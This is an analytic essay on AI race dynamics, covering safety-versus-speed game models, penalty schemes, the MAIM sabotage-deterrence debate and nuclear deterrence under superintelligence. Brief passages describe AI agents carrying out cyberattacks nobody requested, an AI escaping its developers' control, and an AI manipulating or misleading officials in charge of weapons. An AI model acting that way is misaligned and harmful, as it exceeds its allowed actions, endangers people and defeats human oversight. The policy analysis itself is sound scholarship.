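Most rivals will never fight, but they can still endanger each other by neglecting safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of caution, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its speed is its capability minus its caution. The fastest team builds the AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's caution. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a rival's safe victory is as good for the team as its own, and when e is 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

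When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were more cautious, the follower would do better by dropping some of its precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's caution is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance is 50 per cent, and at 0.2 it is zero.

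Surprisingly, information also makes the race more dangerous in this model. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a caution of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know everything, the average lead of a third gives an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, the same change in information raises the chance from zero to about 42 per cent. A team has more to gain from dropping a few precautions when it knows a rival is just behind it than when it can't tell how close the race is.

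Adding more teams also makes each developer more reckless. At an enmity of 1, caution falls from 0.5 with two uninformed teams to 0.2 with five. This weakens the argument that more rivals would keep the peace by making it harder for an attacker to defeat everyone.

*Racing to the Precipice* gives some support to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's advice to limit what AIs know about each other. But the teams in its model have no way to agree on a minimum safety standard. Governments that wanted to agree on one would need information about each other to check compliance.

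### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow the race

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams weigh the danger against the prize. But Tan (2025, revised May 2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the danger may have no effect on when teams deploy.

Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, and the player who deployed it gets V except for a share S, which goes to the follower. Otherwise there is a catastrophe and each player loses D.

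leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following if V exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), regardless of D.

Suppose the AGI is worth 5, deployment costs 1, the chance of alignment is 80 per cent, each player would lose 20 in a catastrophe, and the follower gains nothing from the AGI. The leader can expect 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, and the follower −4. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, yet each would rather deploy than let the other do it. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 1.25 to 6.25. If each player would lose 100 instead of 20, the region extends to 26.25, but players still start deploying at 1.25. With the loss at 20, someone who cared equally about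 both players would deploy only if the AGI was worth at least 11.25.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that refrains from attacking normally survives. The destruction a nuclear war would cause therefore gives states a reason to wait rather than attack, and the more destructive the war would be, the stronger the deterrent.

The race intensifies if each player believes it is the more careful one. A player that gives its own AGI an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, and its rival's 70 per cent, can reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 2 if it goes first. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a system with no economic value to keep its rival from going first. Such a player races faster the more it fears a catastrophe.

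### What the rival would do otherwise

The catastrophe cancels out of Tan's comparison between leading and following only if holding back does not make it less likely. That assumption is doubtful even under Tan's own equations, in which safety improves with research time. Tan compares the two choices at the same date, but a rival that deploys a year later should deploy a safer system.

Suppose an extra year raises the chance of alignment from 80 to 90 per cent. If a player would lose 20 in a catastrophe, it can expect −2 from letting its rival go first next year and −1 from deploying now, so it deploys. If it would lose 100, it can expect −10 from waiting and −17 from deploying, so it waits. Waiting becomes the better choice once the loss exceeds 30, so a larger catastrophe does restrain the race after all.

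The rival might not deploy. Assume that the chance of alignment is still 80 per cent and that the outcome where nobody deploys counts as zero. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 20, holding back is better when the chance that the rival deploys is below 25 per cent. If it counts as a loss of 100, that threshold rises to 85 per cent. Tan's result is the special case where the rival is certain to deploy at once.

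Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon studied the opposite situation in a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. As Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In their model, the players choose before a race begins. A player who starts racing creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so the catastrophe counts against racing rather than against restraint. Tan replies that the race is already under way and that each side should assume the other is accelerating.

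The two results are compatible because one concerns what to do if the rival will stop too, and the other what to do if it won't. Evidence about a rival's plans may therefore matter more than better estimates of how bad a catastrophe would be. But those plans depend on what the rival expects, as in Hanson's total tech wars.

Monitoring would help during part of the race. Tan expects a leader to prioritise safety if it can confirm that its rival is years away from AGI. Near the end, however, a follower could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose everything, and it might then deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

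### Fines, shared prizes and warning shots

If the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy because both players suffer it equally, a penalty that falls only on the player who deploys should restore caution. Tan proposes that developers deposit money beforehand, in escrow or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In the equations, the penalty has to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe, because the leader disregards both its own loss and the other player's. In the example above, the penalty would be 40, although the AGI is worth only 5.

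In Tan's equation, the developer pays the penalty only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned, a one in five chance, but in the accompanying text it loses its deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate. If deploying without a certificate always meant losing the deposit, a smaller deposit of 8 would make the developer just as cautious. Tan accepts that no one could post collateral against the end of the world, and recommends smaller penalties aimed mainly at disasters that people would survive.

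The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received half, neither player would gain by going first. If the loss from a catastrophe is 20, a follower's share of 44 per cent is enough to delay deployment until it benefits the two players jointly. The required share rises to 49 per cent if the loss is 100.

Both schemes are conceivable for companies under one government, since courts could enforce them. Between states, they face the commitment problem. Tan assumes that the winner will dominate everyone else, and a state in that position could decline to pay. A promise to share would be credible only if the follower already held something the winner couldn't take back, such as control over part of the computing power.

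Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow the race unless it leads to new penalties or a shared prize. Some people hope that fear alone will make everyone cooperate, but Tan argues that the disaster would only raise estimates of a harm that does not affect the decision to race. This prediction was partly tested in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls this the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and cites it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as one of two reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

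The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, was less receptive. He ruled out a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China, according to a Reuters report relayed by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The incident seems to have changed the views of several people who run AI companies, contrary to what the model would suggest, but left the rivalry between states much as it was.

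### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the two main assumptions of those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea. If the advantage is decisive, rivals have reason to attack before the project is finished. A system could overpower every army and every other AI only if its capabilities grew extremely quickly, which is when control is hardest. Whoever controlled it would also have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so winning the race might end American democracy.

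They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which racing is the better choice only if the other side races. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and restraint against a racing rival 0. With these numbers, restraint is better if the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. Even very imperfect verification could therefore be enough to make restraint the better choice.

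The result depends almost entirely on the 2, the payoff for racing alone. If a government put that payoff at 12, it would race whatever its rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a secure victory would be worth 20. If the winner has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding war and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of controlling its AI, racing alone is worth about 16, which is more than mutual restraint. If both chances are 60 per cent, racing alone is worth about 7, which is less than mutual restraint. People who disagree about racing often agree on the structure of the game but disagree about these two probabilities.

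Katzke and Futerman are rather optimistic about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres, though they concede that this could change if training became more efficient or were spread over many sites. If progress came mostly from software, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, a state could gain years on its rival without building anything a satellite could see.

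Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and restraint against a racing rival 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because racing together makes several independent catastrophes more likely, including war, misuse of AI that works as intended, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving the technical problem of alignment would directly remove only one of the five dangers they list. Many of the remedies for the others, such as legislation and treaties, can't be sped up much.

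Racing would also undermine technical safety work. Much of that work is testing whether a system is dangerous, and a developer that can't stop without falling behind has little use for the results. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it.

Next, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not be decisive. An AI at level 30 might defeat a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and the follower could close the gap by stealing the leader's model. They add that an intelligence explosion would make it harder for any government to keep control of its AI, so the AI might end up with the decisive advantage instead of the state that built it.

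At this point racing alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because racing is better than restraint if the rival races. Even a slight suspicion that the rival will race would therefore make racing the better choice.

Their argument still works because one side's choice affects the other's. Suppose a rival is 90 per cent likely to race if its opponent races, and 30 per cent likely if its opponent doesn't. The opponent's expected payoff is then 2.1 from restraint and 1.2 from racing. They take no position on how to deal with a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They think cooperation and carefully limited threats of sabotage could make a rival's restraint more likely.

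In July 2025, they could still write that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment, researchers moving freely between countries, and the many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Since then American leaders have openly treated AI as a contest with China, as technology executives had already been encouraging them to do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full page in *The Washington Post* just after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell the new president that America had to win the "AI War".

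### The case for staying ahead

People who want America to race do not generally deny the danger. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead gives a country time for safety work. A country two years ahead can stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are under control, which a country only two months ahead can't do. If the initial risk of losing control were 20 per cent, and every six months of extra safety work halved it, using a two-year lead for that work would reduce the risk to about 1 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent for a two-month lead.

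Aschenbrenner expects that once China's leaders recognise what is at stake, they will compete seriously by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He argues that a treaty would be unstable because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it. He proposes instead that democracies get ahead first and then impose safety rules on everyone else, much as the United States did with nuclear non-proliferation.

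This is a reasonable answer to Tan's model, which gives neither player a lead to use for safety work. It is less convincing against the commitment problem. A two-year lead gives the leader time for safety work, but it also gives the follower the strongest reason to attack. In the example above, the longer lead reduces the risk of losing control by about 15 percentage points more than the shorter one. If the longer lead increased the risk of an equally catastrophic war by more than that, the shorter lead would be safer.

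Amodei wants to slow AI development without falling behind. The September essay's main reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. Amodei thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified.

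Amodei would have democracies slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. Amodei expects those projects to run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and to put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily if they succeed. The same belief makes Tan's players race harder, but Amodei draws a more moderate conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

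Karpf observes that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the current ranking, so a leader has a selfish reason to want one. This helps explain why rivals might distrust the proposal, though it is not an argument against slowing down.

How much the United States would lose by slowing down also depends on what its lead consists of. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack argues that the lead consists mainly of having about nine times as much computing power as China, and much less of being a few months ahead in research. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore use up its research lead on safety and security and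 still keep pace afterwards with only part of its computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that the concrete demands of safety campaigners would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent.

If Parrack is right, the United States can be more careful than either Aschenbrenner or Amodei supposes. But an American computing advantage that survives a slowdown would hardly reassure China. Anthropic says that democracies must lead in AI, and Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls even while it pursues coordination with Beijing. The Chinese experts Qi quotes see slowing down and racing ahead as two ways of containing their country. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Beijing might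 respond by moving against Taiwan, attacking American interests or disrupting the American AI effort. A slowdown would do little to remove that motive if it left China permanently behind, but letting China catch up would require the United States to give up the lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to keep.

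## Policy analysis: whether the threat of sabotage can keep rivals level

A country that is falling behind could try to stop the leader's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a strategy around this possibility in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

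They reason that a government whose rival is close to superintelligence has a reason to disable the project first, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI and would put everyone in danger if it loses control. A rival that understands this should hold back. They claim that AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

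Sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state would start with small, covert interference and move to more open and destructive measures only if the rival's AI project continued, giving the rival a chance to back down at each step. The final step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Several measures are meant to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which kinds of project they would not tolerate, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. The wider strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying economically and militarily competitive. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the whole package the "Multipolar Strategy".

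### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Sabotage under MAIM is preventive because a state attacks a project that has not yet harmed anyone, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack, as it does under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list the features that made nuclear deterrence reliable. A missile launch is unmistakable, visible and easy to trace. The victim's weapons would survive and reach their targets, and they do nothing until launched. Both sides know all this. Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage of AI lacks or may lack each of these features. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need most of them, because sabotage stops a training run whether or not the victim knows who did it, and the saboteur doesn't need weapons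 that can survive a first strike.

That is a fair reply, but Mazarr identifies a more serious difference. Cold War deterrence held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be able and willing to strike first. In Schelling's story, an armed householder and an armed burglar may each shoot for fear that the other will shoot first, and MAIM would give both sides a standing reason to attack.

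In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that gives only its author's views, David Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes even a successful project not worth completing. The MAIM proposal relies mainly on denial, which is usually less provocative but has to be very reliable when the prize is large. Suppose a project costs 1 and success is worth 20. A government that considers only average returns will go ahead unless sabotage has at least a 95 per cent chance of stopping the project. If success is worth 100, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. A cautious government might be deterred by a lower chance of failure, but one that feared losing everything to a rival might go ahead regardless.

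### Whether rivals could see a breakthrough coming

Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. Spies can learn more, but Abecassis points out that even developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training run. Jason Ross Arnold has warned that poor observability and sudden capability gains could catch states off guard.

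Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these problems make conflict more likely, but attribute them to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. In their view, a government that feared a breakthrough would be tempted to attack even if no one had proposed a deterrence regime. They also think the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

According to Abecassis, a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it needs a credible threat to obtain the inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that is a kind of blackmail that states have good reason to resist.

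False alarms are the main danger. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that a rival has begun fully automated AI research this year. Suppose also that intelligence agencies would detect it 90 per cent of the time if it had, and would wrongly report it 10 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Only about a third of their warnings would then be correct. In earlier conflict models, uncertainty about a rival was a reason for caution, but under MAIM the same uncertainty could lead a state to sabotage a harmless project.

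Verification would reduce the problem. Brundage's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, suggests accounting for how companies and countries use their computing power, so that only an acceptably small amount remains unexplained. This is possible because each chip can do a limited number of calculations per second and few companies make the most advanced chips. But Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years to research and negotiate.

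### Where the red line would be

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, the launch of a weapon. Hendrycks has proposed drawing one for AI at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion. A developer could approach this line gradually by automating a little more of its research each month. Its activities would change little from one month to the next, so a rival would find it hard to justify an attack on any particular day.

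Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" behaviour also influence people. Governments could clarify their positions through regular talks, and if that failed, an early act of minor sabotage would show that a developer had gone too far.

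Deterring attacks on a power grid is a weak comparison for deterring automated AI research. A country gives up almost nothing by not attacking its rival's grid, so it has no reason to go near the limit. Staying well away from automated AI research would mean giving up much of what makes AI companies productive. An ambiguous threat might still make a government more cautious, but companies would have strong incentives to test it.

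Brundage would tie threats to agreed safety and security standards. A country that broke a written rule would know why it faced punishment, and other countries could check the accusation. Such standards would be much clearer than a private judgement that a rival has become too capable, but rivals would have to agree on them first.

### Sabotage that only delays

Developers monitor training closely and save copies of the model along the way, so if it is sabotaged they can often restore an earlier version. Hardware is harder to destroy when it is spread over many sites with different equipment. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis, who therefore expects sabotage to slow a determined rival without stopping it.

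Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in a RAND commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, also argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up a project voluntarily, because it would lose the project either way and end up about as badly off.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop anyone. If states threaten to sabotage only projects that use the most dangerous methods, developers have a reason to use safer ones. That partly answers the RAND objection, because a developer that avoided automated research could keep its data centres and most of its business. A rival that continued anyway would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They hope to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can build a more stable arrangement based on verification.

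Whether sabotage keeps rivals level depends on how long it delays each side. Suppose one country is six months ahead. A four-month delay leaves it two months ahead, and a six-month delay makes the two countries equal. A one-year delay puts it six months behind, with the same reason to attack that its rival had before. If each side delays the other by six months, the original gap remains. Sabotage therefore keeps rivals level only when the follower delays the leader by more than the leader delays it, but not by too much more.

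Stealing the leader's model might keep rivals level better than damaging it would. A defender of MAIM, commenting below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the capability gap. Unlike damage, theft can't overshoot, because the thief at best catches up. It also destroys nothing. But it gives a second country the dangerous system that MAIM was supposed to prevent.

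### Sabotage that comes too late

Abecassis considers it plausible that automated research would move too fast for a rival to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put superintelligence months to years after automated research, which would leave plenty of time. If that proved wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

Suppose a rival needs two months to detect automated research, one to decide how to respond and one to act. On Davidson and Houlden's estimates, the leader might well gain more than three years of progress in those four months, but would be unlikely to gain more than ten. An attack would therefore usually come in time to prevent the most extreme lead, but often too late to prevent a large one. The leader might also use its new capabilities to block the attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that this ability would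 in effect give the fastest developer a veto over its rival's strategy.

A very slow takeoff makes sabotage less necessary, because no one gets far enough ahead to dominate. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate, Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

Abecassis would move the limit much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to monitor and leave more time to act, but the limit would delay many of AI's benefits. If the American lead consists mainly of computing power, as Parrack argues, a cap on computing power would also remove most of that lead, giving China good reason to propose one and the United States good reason to refuse.

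### Escalation against a nuclear power

A state that sabotages a nuclear-armed rival takes a risk even if it starts with a cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and making its progress hard to judge.

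According to Mazarr, the RAND critics also doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They expect each side to watch the other's progress with near-paranoia, creating "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also worry that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. A graduated set of smaller measures would at least give it other options to try first.

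This is a good argument for having a ladder once a government has decided it must act. But if states don't yet think they must act, telling them that a rival's research could amount to an act of war may create the danger that MAIM is meant to manage. The ladder's safety also depends on the victim reading a small attack as a warning. A government that suspected it was the start of a disarming attack might not wait for the next step.

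### Whether superintelligence could remove a nuclear deterrent

The case for sabotage depends on the fear that a superintelligent rival could disarm or overpower a nuclear state. Fearon, who described the commitment problem, argues in the same RAND collection that this is unlikely.

Before nuclear weapons, a small country's survival depended on its army, its economy and its allies. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, because it can destroy cities without first defeating an army. Even very fast economic growth from AI would not change that. Fearon's argument therefore rules out the most direct way to turn a decisive economic advantage into a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

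A leader could escape this vulnerability only with a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and the leader could never rehearse them together under real conditions. If a plan had a thousand independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent each, it would succeed 90 per cent of the time, leaving a one in ten chance of retaliation.

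Better AI might raise those numbers, but a leader would also have to trust them. Fearon doubts that anyone could reliably estimate the chance of success of something so complicated and untested. The defender can make the problem harder by using decoys and moving at random, since no amount of intelligence can predict a random choice before it is made. Fearon cites Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable.

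Disabling a rival's command systems would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate those systems from outside networks more thoroughly. The follower could respond to missile defence with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons by other means. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently partly because of concern about American missile defences.

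Fearon admits that ordinary countermeasures might fail if an AI could manipulate or extort the people in charge of the weapons, but treats this as a remote possibility that would create even larger problems than the loss of a nuclear deterrent. However, an AI might only have to mislead a government into believing that its forces were safe, or persuade a few officials to delay an order, neither of which would require mind control.

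Rendall and colleagues also object to Fearon's question of how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that we can't currently conceive of. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They quote Deudney and Singh, who say that an artificial superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally attributed to gods. Human speculation about whether it could disarm us might then be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a reason not to rule anything out, but it doesn't help a government estimate how likely the danger is or decide what to do about it.

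The speed of the response matters more, as it did for Southland and its submarines. Fearon mentions that time lags could matter in the corresponding contest between conventional forces, and the same should be true of nuclear ones. But a country can take some countermeasures today without knowing what the leader will invent, such as dispersing its launchers, improving its decoys and isolating its command systems. Its deterrent is most at risk if it waits to see what superintelligence can do before starting these measures.

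Even a secure nuclear deterrent would not protect a country from every loss. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the side that cares more can accept a greater risk of nuclear war. A government would accept a very high risk if its survival were threatened, but it might not do so over the slow loss of foreign markets. The country leading in AI could therefore become much richer, take disputed territory that mattered less to its rival, and interfere with its rival's AI research without provoking a nuclear response. Fearon's argument covers only states, not AIs acting on their own goals.

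LawAI argues that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world, but if AGI threatens deterrence, every country is in danger whoever wins, because governments will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. A country that is behind in the race therefore has much less reason to sabotage the leader if deterrence survives. If deterrence is threatened, it has a strong reason to do so, but strengthening its own nuclear forces may still be safer than attacking another country's data centres.

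### Why a government might attack anyway

Karl Mueller stresses in his chapter of the RAND collection that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a government into a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Those fears may be difficult to correct because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win a war. One of them might also have suffered a cyberattack without knowing it, and so enter a crisis with weaker forces than it thought.

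Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would start a preventive war, partly because of Burdette and Demelash's RAND paper, but they think the danger would be much greater if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government that had dismissed superintelligence as science fiction could then change its mind within weeks, with no agreed thresholds and little time for talks. An AI crisis could also lead to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

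Sarah Kreps, also writing in the RAND collection, thinks that a long period of ambiguity before AGI would be the most dangerous, and that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. But speed alone wouldn't make the race transparent, because a company trying to win has more reason to hide its work, and a rival has less time to interpret what it discovers.

Chinese officials do not seem to be thinking in MAIM's terms. According to Mazarr, most reports on their views agree that they do not expect to face a profound strategic disadvantage soon. They see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model, and open-weight models could win influence abroad. Delaney adds that doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence appears more common among influential people in China than in the United States. These are Western summaries of Chinese opinion,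 and a government planning sabotage would have no reason to announce it. If the summaries are accurate, China is less likely to attack soon but could be more shocked later.

The leader might also become the target of an American strike. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. Its author is Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The South China Morning Post, quoted in ludditus's *Look who wants to start another war!*, reported that Stokes wanted the United States to prepare for extreme measures, including espionage and strikes on data centres, to stop China from reaching AGI first. At an online event, Stokes said that agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence would justify such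 measures.

That is advice to plan for a contingency, and the blog's title overstates it. Stokes has acknowledged that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. Deciding in advance what evidence an attack would require could prevent a panicked decision. But Chinese planners will hear that Washington is preparing for strikes, and they are unlikely to be reassured that the plans are only for a contingency.

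### The odds, and whether success would be desirable

Delaney estimates that there is about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. This figure comes from multiplying three probabilities: a 70 per cent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence; a 60 per cent chance that, if China expects this, it will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months; and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

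These probabilities are one analyst's judgements, and the combined probability is sensitive to them. It would be about 12 per cent if each of the three steps had a 50 per cent chance, and about 51 per cent if each had an 80 per cent chance. The steps also influence each other, as Delaney recognises, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

To judge whether MAIM's success would be desirable, Delaney compares a future in which the United States races alone with one in which sabotage forces both countries to slow down. The second would give researchers more time to align AI with human values but could also lead to nuclear war. If racing has a 50 per cent chance of ending with aligned AI, a joint slowdown raises that to 70 per cent, and a nuclear war is as bad as misaligned AI, then MAIM is the better choice as long as its risk of nuclear war is below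 about 29 per cent. For someone who values a future shared with China only 80 per cent as much as one led by the United States, the limit falls to about 11 per cent.

People who disagree about these numbers will want opposite policies. Someone who prefers MAIM might build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and keep their cybersecurity below the strongest possible level. Someone who prefers to race would harden and disperse the data centres. Weak security carries a risk that MAIM's supporters can't easily avoid, since a laboratory open to Chinese intelligence may also be open to criminals and other states. Research on verification is useful under either policy.

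### Making attacks pointless

Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, would reverse MAIM's priorities. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, watch each other's progress closely, keep investing so that neither fell decisively behind, and make their societies much harder to damage. In a 2026 paper, Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, propose a similar strategy called AGI Rideout. Its aim is to make the AI industry better able to withstand attacks and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the AI race.

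Both proposals borrow more from Cold War deterrence than MAIM does, because they try to ensure that neither side can gain much from a first strike. Hardening and dispersing data centres is stabilising under Mazarr's plan, but under MAIM a rival could take the same work as preparation for a bid for dominance. Two countries that followed different doctrines could therefore easily frighten each other.

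Mazarr's case depends on progress being gradual and uneven. If superintelligence arrives through a thousand small steps, in some fields long before others, no single moment gives one country complete superiority. New discoveries would also take years to test and manufacture. Mazarr concedes that a single, obvious threshold could change this. A government that expected permanent defeat would then have little reason to keep a promise not to attack, which is the commitment problem.

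Hardened data centres would also make it more difficult for outsiders to stop an AI that had escaped its developers' control. MAIM at least leaves other states able to intervene. Under a resilience strategy, they would have to rely on the developer to shut down its own system, or on defences that could withstand the AI.

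## Historical cases: technological jumps, monopolies and strikes on rival programmes

Governments have faced similar choices before, mostly over nuclear weapons. The cases are few, and researchers have often sought out dramatic ones, so how they selected cases matters.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts spent several years collecting technologies that had suddenly become much better, as a rough guide to whether AI might do the same. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years early it came:

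jump in years = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is worth at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judges that it clearly breaks with the earlier trend.

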